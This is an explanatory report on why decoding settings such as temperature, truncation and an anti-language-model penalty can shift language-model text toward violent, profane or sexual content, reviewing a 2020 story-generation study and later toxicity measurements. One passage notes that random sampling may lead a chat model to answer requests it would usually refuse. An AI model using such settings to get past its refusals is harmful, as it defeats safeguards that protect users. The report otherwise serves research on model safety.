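# Why decoding choices can shift a language model toward violent, sexual or profane content

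## How a language model chooses its words, and what decoding settings change

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Chatbots, story generators and writing assistants all run on such models. Their output depends on training, which fixes the estimates, and on decoding, the procedure that turns those estimates into text. Anyone who runs a model can often change its decoding settings in seconds without retraining it, usually in the hope of more varied writing. Changing the settings sometimes has other effects too. In 2020, researchers turned up a setting meant to make machine-written stories less generic, and also got more swearing, violence and dark humour. This report uses "intense content" to mean violent, sexual, profane or darkly humorous text. There are several competing explanations for why a decoding setting would affect intense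 content, and each starts from how a model picks a single word.

### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed and typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The decoding procedure picks one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the longer text. Because each token becomes part of the input for every later step, one odd choice can redirect the rest of the text.

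The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unexpected token has high surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal over the whole distribution. It is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The tail is the set of tokens that each have a low probability at a given step. There are tens of thousands of them, so their combined probability can be substantial.

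### Why people want more diversity

The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Beam search looks further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, say 16. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the 16 results with the highest total probability. Both rules favour probable text. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports that beam search works well where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation or summarisation, and less well for stories and dialogue.

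In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how often decoding methods that favor high-probability text get stuck repeating themselves in open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue the openings of web documents 5,000 times, for up to 200 tokens each, and counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding got stuck in 73.66% of passages and beam search in 28.94%, compared with 0.28% for human text. The loops continue because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one.

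People often choose words other than the one the model rates most probable. By GPT-2's estimates, the human text was about as unpredictable as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens at each step, while greedy text was as unpredictable as a choice among 1.5. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that text made up entirely of expected words reads as unnatural because people avoid stating the obvious.

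An alternative is pure sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. This nearly eliminated the repetition (0.22%) but made the text incoherent. Asked to continue a news item about English-speaking unicorns, GPT-2 described them as cattle and had someone remark "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attribute such errors to the tail of the distribution, where the model gives too much total probability to tokens that do not belong. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ (2026) supposes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a 500-token text has about one chance in four million of avoiding them all.

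### Temperature and truncation

Practical decoding sits between these extremes, and temperature is the best-known way of moving along the range. It is a number T that reshapes the distribution before the draw. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. Above 1 the distribution flattens, and below 1 it sharpens. A token ten times as likely as its rival at T = 1 is only about 4.6 times as likely at T = 1.5, and about 27 times as likely at T = 0.7. As T approaches zero the procedure approaches greedy decoding, and software that accepts a setting of exactly 0 usually just switches to greedy or something close to it, since the formula would divide by zero.

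Temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens or remove any of them, so even a very improbable token can still be chosen. For that reason, people usually combine temperature with a truncation rule, which discards some of the least likely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and k stays the same when the distribution changes shape. In Aboulalaâ's example, one token should get nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is", so a fixed k also keeps k − 1 bad ones; after "The story begins with", the same k may exclude good openings.

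Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, commonly 0.9 or 0.95. The set shrinks to one or two tokens when they hold nearly all the probability and grows when the probability is spread over many.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces min-p sampling, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least some fraction, usually 0.05 to 0.1, of the top token's. The method is meant for high temperatures, where top-p starts to let in unlikely tokens. In one example, the model continues a description of a rainbow as the "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" something, and gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3, that falls to 34.4%. Top-p then admits "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

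Typical sampling, a less common rule, keeps the tokens whose surprisal is close to the distribution's entropy, so it can exclude the most likely token as well as the least likely ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a story has reached the words "The stranger reached into his coat and took out a", and only four tokens can follow: "letter" with probability 0.60, "watch" with 0.30, and two intense options, "knife" with 0.08 and "grenade" with 0.02. At T = 1.5 the formula raises each probability to the power 2/3, which gives 0.711, 0.448, 0.186 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.419, gives the new probabilities. The table shows them as rounded percentages, alongside the results for other settings.

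| Setting | letter | watch | knife | grenade | knife or grenade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.7 | 69.7 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| T = 1 | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| T = 1.5 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 18.3 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1.5, top-p 0.9 | 52.9 | 33.3 | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |
| T = 1, min-p 0.1 | 61.2 | 30.6 | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 |

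Raising only the temperature, from 0.7 to 1.5, increases the intense share from 4.5% to 18.3%, a factor of four. In a story with ten such forks, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one knife or grenade is about 37% at T = 0.7, 65% at T = 1 and 87% at T = 1.5.

At T = 1, top-p at 0.9 removes both intense words, because "letter" and "watch" already total 0.90. But systems conventionally apply temperature before truncation. At T = 1.5, "letter" and "watch" total only 0.82, so top-p keeps "knife", with a higher probability than it had at T = 1 without truncation. Raising the temperature therefore loosens the top-p filter too, even if its setting stays the same. Temperature also affects min-p at 0.1, which removes "grenade" at T = 1 but narrowly keeps it at T = 1.5.

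All of this assumes that the intense words are the rare ones, which is the point in dispute. If "knife" had been the 0.60 token and the other three harmless, raising the temperature to 1.5 would have cut the intense share from 60% to 50%. Raising the temperature moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, whether or not they are violent or profane.

### Base models and chat models

GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to predict text. Most people now use chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and decline some requests. This training narrows the next-token distribution. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used entropy to estimate the effective number of plausible next tokens and found it two to five times lower in chat models than in their base models. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

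Decoding settings have less effect when a model has so few likely next words to choose from. Yang and colleagues compared a cautious setting (T = 0.6, top-p 0.9) with pure sampling on science and maths questions. With pure sampling, the base model Llama-3-70B lost 18.6% of its accuracy, while its chat version lost 3.3%. The 8-billion-parameter base and chat models lost 31.5% and 19.8% respectively, so small chat models can still be fairly sensitive to the settings. These figures measure accuracy rather than content, but they give an idea of how much the settings can change a model's output.

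The complaint about chat models is also different, because they seldom loop but tell the same story over and over. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) used prompts from a Reddit writing forum to compare stories by people with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. An automatic comparison chose which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. When a model had written the reference, the comparison usually chose the candidate by the same model, doing so 80 to 90% of the time for nearly all the larger models. When people had written the reference and one of the candidates, it chose the human candidate 30.8% of the time.

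Raising the temperature seems to be a weak way to make a model's output more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel varied T from 0.2 to 1.0 on successive training stages of one small model, OLMo 3 7B. At the first stage, where the model had only learned to imitate example answers, the rate of same-model matches fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as temperature rose. After training on preferences, which rewards some answers over others, the rate barely changed with temperature. They did not test above 1, but *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) did, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the output was often garbled. Some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model in the same work, have no temperature setting. Results about temperature in a base model, including those about intense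 content, may therefore not apply to a chat model.

### How researchers count intense content

There are four common ways to count violent, sexual or profane content. A word list flags any text that contains a listed term. A toxicity classifier, which is a model trained on human labels, returns a score, usually from 0 to 1, that rises with its confidence that the text is offensive. A language-model judge takes a written policy and a text and outputs a label or a grade; *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses both a yes-or-no version and a scale from 1 to 5. Human readers can also label or grade texts, but more slowly. The most widely used classifier has been Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It is scheduled to close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely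 to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that a text scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more severe than one scoring 0.6, because the score reflects only the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic.

Toxicity, negative sentiment, profanity and violence are different quantities, and a decoding setting could raise one without the others. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a commercial moderation service, lists toxic, violent, sexual and profane text as separate categories. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project on Icelandic blog comments, had readers mark negative sentiment (dissatisfaction, criticism, anger, disappointment) separately from toxicity (insults, aggression, provocation). The categories overlap only in part. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), 63% of the toxic messages on a game-streaming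 site contained profanity and 6.6% contained sexual content. These differences matter even more in fiction. A murder described in polite language is violent and probably negative in sentiment, but not profane. Profanity can also appear in cheerful text, such as when a character swears with delight at good news.

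## The 2020 story-writing experiment that raised the question

In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) set out to find which decoding settings make a language model write better stories. They did not plan to study swearing or violence. They took a technique that other researchers had developed to make chatbots' replies less dull and applied it to fiction at several strengths.

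### A cure for dull replies

The technique comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015). Neural chatbots of that period answered almost anything with "I don't know". When Li and colleagues asked one its name, its top three replies were all versions of that phrase, and "My name is Robert" ranked lower. The phrase fits nearly any question and is very common (it appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in their film-subtitle data), so a decoding rule that selects the most probable reply keeps producing it.

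Their remedy was to penalise replies that would be likely whatever the question. In the story experiment, S is the prompt, T is a possible story, and the rule looks for the story with the highest score:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_{T} \left\{ \log p(T|S) - \lambda \log p(T) \right\}$$

The first term is the log-probability of the story given the prompt. The second is the story's log-probability without the prompt, multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty (λ = 0 removes it). The rule is called an anti-language-model objective because the second term penalizes text that is likely under a language model even without the prompt.

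Suppose two words are equally likely given the prompt, but without the prompt one is ten times as likely as the other. The rule then favours the less generic word by a factor of about 1.26 at λ = 0.1, 1.6 at λ = 0.2 and 3.2 at λ = 0.5. The formula describes a search for a single best text, but DeLucia and colleagues combined it with top-p sampling, so in their experiment the penalty changed the odds of drawing each word.

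The technique made chatbots' replies more varied. On film subtitles, it more than tripled the number of different words as a share of all words produced. But the penalty also counts against grammatical sentences, because they too are likely without a prompt, and Li and colleagues found that it could produce ungrammatical replies. The errors tended to come late in a sentence, while the first few words largely determined the rest, so the researchers penalised only the opening words.

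DeLucia and colleagues did the same, applying the penalty to the first 20 tokens of each story and then returning to ordinary decoding. The prompts and stories in their training data averaged about 206 tokens together, so the penalty covered roughly the first tenth of a typical story. (A later method, *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), also subtracts one set of log-probabilities from another, but takes the second set from a smaller model and rules out tokens that the larger model finds too improbable.)

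### The model and the settings

The training stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of 303,358 stories that Fan, Lewis and Dauphin gathered for *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) from a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. DeLucia and colleagues dropped prompts with special requirements, such as a setting in an established fictional universe, and trained GPT-2 further on the rest. For the ratings, they used GPT-2 Medium trained on stories cut off at the third line break or at 256 tokens.

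They first tested top-p, using greedy decoding, pure sampling and five values in between. At 0.3 and below, the output was degenerate, and one greedy story only repeated the word "hey". A top-p of 0.7 got the best average ratings for coherence, fluency and relevance, while 0.9 scored slightly higher for interestingness. They then fixed top-p at 0.7 and set λ to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. They generated one story per setting for each of the same 100 prompts, for a total of 500 stories. They did not vary temperature.

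### What the raters thought

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each story from 1 to 4 on four qualities. These were interestingness (how enjoyable the story was to read), coherence (how well its sentences fitted together), fluency (how natural and grammatical the English was) and relevance (how closely it followed the prompt). At the lowest strength, all four averages rose, although DeLucia and colleagues had expected higher λ to make stories more interesting and relevant but less fluent and coherent.

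| Change in λ | Average ratings | Statistically significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | All four rose | Interestingness, coherence, fluency |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Interestingness and relevance rose; coherence and fluency fell | Fluency |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | Tended to fall | None |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | Fell | All four |

The further gains in interestingness and relevance at λ = 0.2 were therefore small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the benefit at 0.1 and the damage at 0.5. Of the sixteen comparisons (four steps on each of four qualities), eight passed the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one.

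The raters agreed with each other only slightly. On the top-p stories, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was between 0.10 and 0.13 for the four qualities. DeLucia and colleagues gave no figure for the λ stories, which were rated in the same way. Such low agreement makes any single rating very unreliable, but averaging 500 ratings per setting can still reveal a real difference.

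*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) gives a more specific reason for caution. The study also used WritingPrompts and GPT-2 Medium. Three separate groups of workers rated the same 200 human-written stories on three different days, and their average likability ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42. Because the stories were identical, the 0.36-point swing came from the workers alone. Many workers also went too fast to have read carefully. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent under 40 seconds on a task.

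DeLucia and colleagues partly guarded against this by including attention checks and shuffling the stories, so that a careless worker or a bad day would affect all the settings about equally. They removed 28 workers over the two rounds of rating. The ratings are probably good enough to show that a small penalty helped and a large one hurt.

We can learn almost nothing about intense content from the ratings, because nobody asked the raters about it. The closest criterion was how interesting a story was, and the instructions defined an interesting story as creative, original, dynamic "and/or vivid". A gory scene might have raised a story's score for being vivid, or lowered it because a reader disliked the scene, and the average would not show either effect.

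### What the authors noticed

In a single paragraph, DeLucia and colleagues wrote that as λ increased they saw "more cursing, violent content, and jokes featuring sexuality and dark humor". The change was most noticeable around 0.2 and 0.35.

This was their own impression from reading the stories. They did not report how many stories they read or how many were intense. They also did not report any blind coding, in which readers label stories without knowing which setting produced them. Without it, readers who expect high settings to produce more vivid stories may notice blood more readily when they know a story came from a high setting. They ran no toxicity classifier, explaining that their work was about style rather than offensive content.

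The same passage offers a rough check on how reliable their reading was. They thought grammar got noticeably worse at λ = 0.35 and above, which broadly fits the fluency ratings. They also thought λ didn't affect coherence, but the raters scored coherence significantly higher at 0.1 than at 0, and significantly lower at 0.5 than at 0.35. Since only the first impression broadly matched the ratings, it would be unwise to treat the remark about violence and swearing as a measurement.

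An appendix gives one story per penalty setting for a single prompt, in which a parent carries a crying baby out of a room and then hears crying from inside it. With no penalty, the story is a tearful family scene. At 0.1, the narrator is in pain in a hospital. At 0.2, a woman comes home to find her child screaming and covered in blood. At 0.35, the story describes a room of candles and jars, one of them with a swear word written on it, then a confused argument about a puppy. At 0.5, a father comforts his daughter, and the opening line repeats part of the prompt almost word for word.

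These examples fit the claim that the effect was strongest at 0.2 and 0.35, but not a steady rise, since the story at the highest setting is one of the mildest. Five stories are too few to establish either pattern, and the prompt is already the start of a horror story.

They are more useful for seeing where the penalty could have acted. In the story at 0.2, the blood appears in the first sentence, within the first 20 tokens, so the penalty may have helped to choose it. The swear word at 0.35 comes roughly 50 tokens in, long after ordinary decoding had resumed, so the penalty can't have promoted it directly. At most, the penalty produced a strange opening that made a swear word more likely later. If intense content did increase throughout the stories, much of the increase must have been indirect.

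The appendix also includes intense content generated without any penalty. One story about getting dressed has profanity in the middle, and it came from an older model that DeLucia and colleagues used for comparison, with top-k sampling at k = 40. Determining whether λ made such content more frequent therefore requires counting it at each setting, including λ = 0.

### The authors' explanation

DeLucia and colleagues wrote that they "do not have a clear mathematical explanation for this". In their view, the objective only makes the prompt matter more and the language model matter less, and neither change is obviously connected with violence. They tentatively suggested that intense subjects might be somewhat less probable than tame ones, in which case penalising probable text would produce more of them.

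They did not think the change was necessarily bad. Someone who wants more vivid stories and starts with a good enough model might find the setting useful. Crime, war and horror fiction need some violence, so a writing tool that avoided it completely would be poor for those genres. The same setting would be unsuitable in a story app for children.

DeLucia and colleagues also acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined WritingPrompts for hate speech or gender bias, and they had not done so themselves, which makes the result harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues report that the forum told writers to avoid general profanity and inappropriate content, but writers may not have complied. The sample that DeLucia and colleagues printed to illustrate the data is a horror story whose narrator is about to behead someone. They released their code without a filter for offensive stories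 and advised anyone building a writing tool on such a model to consult research on bias and hate speech first.

### How much weight the observation can bear

The observation is good evidence that the change was worth investigating. The researchers were studying something else, did not expect the change and could not explain it, yet they reported it even though it didn't help their main argument. However, the observation doesn't show how large the effect was or separate swearing from violence or sexual jokes. It also comes from one small model trained on one collection of stories. It can't be extended to temperature or top-p, because they change the odds of a word without comparing its probability with and without the prompt.

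Counting the intense stories in the existing sample would have helped, although 100 stories per setting is not many. Even a doubling, from 10 intense stories at λ = 0 to 20 at λ = 0.2, would be of borderline statistical significance. DeLucia and colleagues published their fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium models and the script for the anti-language-model objective in a code repository, which has been read-only since February 2026. Anyone could easily generate a few thousand stories at each setting and have readers label them without knowing the setting. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) ran a toxicity classifier on text generated from WritingPrompts, but it varied temperature, top-k and top-p rather than λ.

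There are four main explanations for why a decoding setting might change the amount of intense content. The first builds on the authors' own guess that violent and profane wording is less probable than tame wording. The second is that the anti-language-model objective favours words that the prompt makes more likely, and if the prompt is about a murder, those words may well be violent. The third is that the training text and the opening words set the tone, and decoding only affects how often a story turns dark in ways the model has already learned. The fourth is that random sampling may occasionally lead a chat model to answer a request it would usually refuse. This can't explain the 2020 result, because GPT-2 is a base model.

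## First explanation: violent and profane wording is less probable than tame wording

If DeLucia and colleagues guessed correctly that intense subjects are less probable than tame ones, the effect they noticed could occur without any special link between their penalty and violence. Any setting that moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, such as a higher temperature or a larger k or p, would produce more profanity, violence and other unusual content.

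The anti-language-model objective would have the same effect because it penalizes words that are likely without the prompt. If a profane word is 100 times less likely than a polite one without the prompt, the penalty multiplies its odds against the polite word by 1.6 at λ = 0.1 and by 10 at λ = 0.5. Intense content should therefore have been most common at the highest strength. DeLucia and colleagues noticed it most around 0.2 and 0.35, although the poor quality of the stories at 0.5 may have made it harder to spot.

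This explanation is attractive because it covers several decoding settings at once. It would also account for the finding in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) that settings with more diverse output also gave more text with negative sentiment.

### How small changes add up

The change in any one word's probability can be tiny and still be visible in a whole story. If each word has a probability q of being intense, independently of the others, the chance of at least one intense word in n words is

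$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A 200-word story has an 18% chance of containing at least one intense word at q = 0.1%, and a 33% chance at q = 0.2%. In 100 stories at each setting, about 15 more would contain an intense word at the higher q, even though the setting changed only one word in a thousand.

Swear words aren't independent of each other, because a character who swears once will probably swear again. At the same average rate, swearing therefore appears in a smaller share of stories than the formula gives. But because swear words cluster, a decoding setting that produces a few more first swear words can produce many more in total.

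### The 2022 toxicity sweep

The best early measurements are in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, in which Xu, He, He and McAuley tested two base models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL, which has about twice as many parameters. Each model continued 5,000 premises from WritingPrompts, such as "The root password for the universe is discovered", for up to 200 tokens. Each also continued the 5,000 most toxic openings, such as "The men started swearing at me, called me", from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments that tend to elicit toxic text. The researchers varied four decoding settings separately (temperature, k, p and the number of beams) and averaged the Perspective API scores of the continuations, excluding the prompts.

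With story prompts, toxicity rose as k or temperature increased. Raising p increased toxicity only above about 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL. Xu and colleagues inferred that toxic tokens are more likely to be in the last 10% of GPT-2's probability and the last 20% of CTRL's. A 200-token text sampled without truncation would contain about 20 tokens from GPT-2's last 10%, so only a few would need to be offensive to raise the score. Low-probability tokens can also make text incoherent, so some of the extra toxicity may have come from incoherent stories and not directly from offensive words among those tokens.

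Toxic prompts led to higher toxicity scores with every decoding method, and the trends reversed. More diverse settings now lowered toxicity, while beam search raised it, especially with more beams. According to the researchers, toxic tokens are among the most likely ones after a toxic opening, so a rule that favours likely tokens favours them. This supports the idea that decoding settings work by moving probability between likely and unlikely tokens. But it also means that the probability of toxic words depends on the prompt, and that a conservative setting can increase toxicity.

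The story-prompt result is also less helpful for explaining the 2020 observation than it first appears. DeLucia and colleagues used top-p at 0.7, which would normally exclude the whole region where GPT-2's toxic tokens supposedly are. The penalty would have had to lift those tokens into the top 70% of the probability mass before they could appear in a story.

#### A closer look at k

The paper also gives exact averages for GPT-2 Large at three values of k, as the baseline for a method of reducing toxicity. The table shows them on a scale from 0 to 100. Diversity is the average of two ratios, distinct words to total words and distinct word pairs to total word pairs.

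| | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, story prompts | 21.56 | 20.60 | 20.89 |
| Diversity, story prompts | 54.05 | 62.39 | 68.03 |
| Toxicity, toxic prompts | 49.17 | 48.03 | 46.98 |
| Diversity, toxic prompts | 61.74 | 68.68 | 73.16 |

With story prompts, quadrupling k made the text about a quarter more diverse and, if anything, slightly less toxic. Any rise in toxicity the researchers saw with k must have come mostly from values outside this range. The tail explanation could still be right, because the fortieth most likely token is often a sensible one, so these settings include little of the tail. But the result does show that more diverse text is not automatically more toxic.

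This may also explain why top-k and top-p behave differently, because top-p sometimes keeps far more than 40 tokens. Hewitt, Manning and Liang report in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) that with GPT-2 it keeps more than ten thousand after the word "The". The two methods differ less on average. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), a comparison across ten models, top-p kept an average of 73 tokens per step and top-k about 50, but top-p kept tokens deep in the tail of the distribution whenever the model was uncertain, as it often is at the start of a story.

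The same work suggests a good test of the tail explanation. The researchers reversed the usual order of temperature and truncation by choosing the permitted tokens at T = 1 and then applying the higher temperature only to those. With min-p, the text kept its quality up to T = 3 in this order but collapsed in the usual one. They measured quality, not toxicity, but the same comparison would work for toxicity. If newly admitted tail tokens cause the extra intense content, most of it should disappear when the temperature can no longer admit them.

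Beam search is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It looks for the most probable text, so with ordinary story prompts it should give some of the tamest results. Yet Xu and colleagues advise against it for creative writing, partly because of its "relatively high repetition and toxicity". They based that advice on both sets of prompts, so the toxic prompts may account for the toxicity. Repetition could also contribute, since a loop that contains an insult repeats it many times.

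### Is the model's distribution too flat?

Xu and colleagues also claimed that language models amplify the toxicity of their training text. They scored 5,000 passages from WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and the average was 0.133. GPT-2 Large's stories averaged 0.216 at k = 10, about 60% higher. To find out why, they plotted how often tokens occur in WebText alongside the average probability that GPT-2 gives them. The two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.96, but GPT-2's distribution was flatter. They concluded that random sampling draws toxic tokens in the tail more often than people wrote them.

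There is a good theoretical reason to expect some flattening. In training, a model's penalty for each token is the surprisal it gave to the token that actually came next, and this grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The safest policy is to leave a little probability on everything. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

$$p_{\text{model}}(v) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{true}}(v) + \varepsilon\,u(v)$$

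Here p_true is the distribution of real text, u is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and ε is the small share of probability that the model uses for hedging.

This kind of flattening would increase profanity only slightly, because it also raises the probability of harmless words, and there are far more of those. Most of what it adds is words that make no sense in context. Suppose ε is 3%, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and 100 of them are profane. Flattening then adds 0.006 percentage points to the profane share of the text. If that share was 0.04%, it becomes about 0.045%, a change nobody would notice by reading. The effect on a very rare slur is proportionally larger. A slur that people use once in ten million tokens becomes seven times as common, but still appears only once in about 1.4 million.

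The evidence that GPT-2 amplified toxicity through the tail is also weak. At k = 10 the model can choose only from its ten most likely tokens, so the tail plays no direct part, but the stories still scored 60% above the baseline. Something else must account for most of that gap. The most likely cause is that the baseline comes from general web pages, while the model was writing fiction. One of the premises has a stranger arrive at a family's door with a gun. Stories people wrote from the same premises might well score above 0.133, which would be easy to check because WritingPrompts includes such stories.

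The plot is also limited because it covers only the 200 most frequent tokens, which are mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of". A close match among these tokens is weak evidence about rare words. *GRAFT* (2026) gives an example from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another. In 1,000 samples from each of three such models, common words were almost exactly as frequent as in human text, but rare words were too scarce. The overall entropy of the word frequencies still looked normal because common words dominate it. GPT-2 works differently, so this isn't evidence that it also uses too few rare words, but it shows that a plot of common tokens can't settle whether it does.

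LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) tested this more directly in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they built an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and compared the new models' estimates with the true probabilities for 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probability of sentences from this language, especially the rarest ones. They also overestimated the probability of sentences that the researchers had garbled. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it.

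If ordinary language models have the same fault, sampling from them should produce too much broken text and too little text that is unusual but well-formed. Swear words that make no sense in their sentence would be more common than in human writing, while competent murder scenes and dark jokes would be less common. DeLucia and colleagues reported jokes and violent content as well as cursing. A joke has to be fairly coherent to be recognisable, so flatness seems a poor explanation for that part of their findings.

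### How rare are intense words in human writing?

Models learn their probabilities from text that people wrote, so another test of the explanation is whether people rarely use intense words. In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) took standard lists of words that volunteers had rated from unpleasant to pleasant (1,034 words in English, 2,902 in German and 1,034 in Spanish). They looked up how often each word occurs on the web and calculated its surprisal from that frequency alone. Unpleasant words had higher surprisal in all three languages, with correlations between pleasantness and surprisal of −0.33 to −0.40.

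This supports the tail explanation, but the relationship is weak. Pleasantness accounts for only 11 to 16% of the variation in surprisal. "Dead" occurs 48.4 times per million words, about seven times as often as "sunrise", so a setting that favoured rare words would favour "sunrise" over "dead". When Garcia and colleagues took context into account by estimating surprisal from sequences of four words, the correlation weakened to −0.25 in English, −0.16 in Spanish and −0.05 in German. This may be partly because, as they note, the estimates become less accurate for longer sequences. But a language model uses far more than a few words of context, so the relationship may be even weaker there.

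They also checked whether strongly emotional words of either sort were rarer than neutral ones. They found no significant relationship in English and only a weak one in German and Spanish, so emotional force alone doesn't put a word in the tail.

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, used much more data and found instead that rarer words were almost as happy as common ones. They paid native speakers of ten languages to rate about 100,000 common words from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings for each word. Happy words outnumbered sad ones in all 24 text collections, and the average rating typically fell by only about 0.1 points over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking.

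The two groups then argued about method. In *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015), Dodds and colleagues objected that their critics had matched a mixed list of words to a collection of books, so that "lolz" and "bieber" counted as rare book words while many real book words were missing. The dispute matters little here because both methods show that sadder words are slightly rarer in English books. The critics' method gives a correlation of 0.105 between a word's happiness and its frequency (on a logarithmic scale). Dodds and colleagues' method gives −0.042 between happiness and rank, where a higher rank number means a rarer word. Neither correlation accounts for much more than 1% of the variation.

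These studies measured pleasantness, which is only a rough proxy for intensity, and Dodds and colleagues included only the most common words, so the studies provide little evidence about slurs or specialised gore vocabulary. They provide more evidence about violence, because a story can be very violent in ordinary words such as "shot" and "die".

Swear words are a better case for the tail explanation. Love (2021), in *Swearing in informal spoken English*, counted 16 of them, with their variants, in recordings of British conversation from the 1990s and 2010s. The rates in the table come from samples of 250 speakers per period. The rates were slightly lower over the full set of recordings, at 0.18% and 0.13%, according to De Gruyter's *Exploring Expletives*. Martin Schweinberger and a colleague, in Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’*, describe a count of 597 vulgar forms in 1.7 billion words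 of web text, excluding social media. The last column applies the formula to a 200-word text.

| Text | Share of words | Chance of at least one in 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| British conversation, 1990s | 0.23% | 37% |
| British conversation, 2010s | 0.14% | 24% |
| American web text | 0.036% | 7% |
| British web text | 0.025% | 5% |
| Australian web text | 0.022% | 4% |

Swearing is uncommon in all of them, as the explanation requires. But the rate in British conversation is more than five times the rate in British web text, even though the web count covered many more forms. In the 1990s recordings, Love also found that working-class speakers swore nearly five times as often as middle-class speakers, although that gap had almost vanished by the 2010s. A model that has learned these patterns will give a swear word a higher probability in some contexts than in others.

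### Rare overall, likely in context

A word's overall frequency is an average of its probability over all the contexts in which it might appear. If c stands for a context, then

$$p(w) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(w \mid c)$$

Suppose a swear word makes up 0.1% of all text. If its probability were 0.1% in every context, it would always be in the tail. If its probability were instead 10% in the one context in a hundred where somebody is furious, and almost zero elsewhere, it would have the same overall frequency but be one of the most likely choices nearly every time it appeared. Garcia and colleagues make the same point with the word "violent", which is much less surprising in a sentence about murderers than in one about fluffy bunnies.

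For temperature, it is possible to work out exactly how unlikely a token has to be before it benefits. Write s(v) for the surprisal of token v and H for the entropy of the next-token distribution. Differentiating the temperature formula at T = 1 gives

$$\frac{d \log p_T(v)}{dT} = s(v) - H$$

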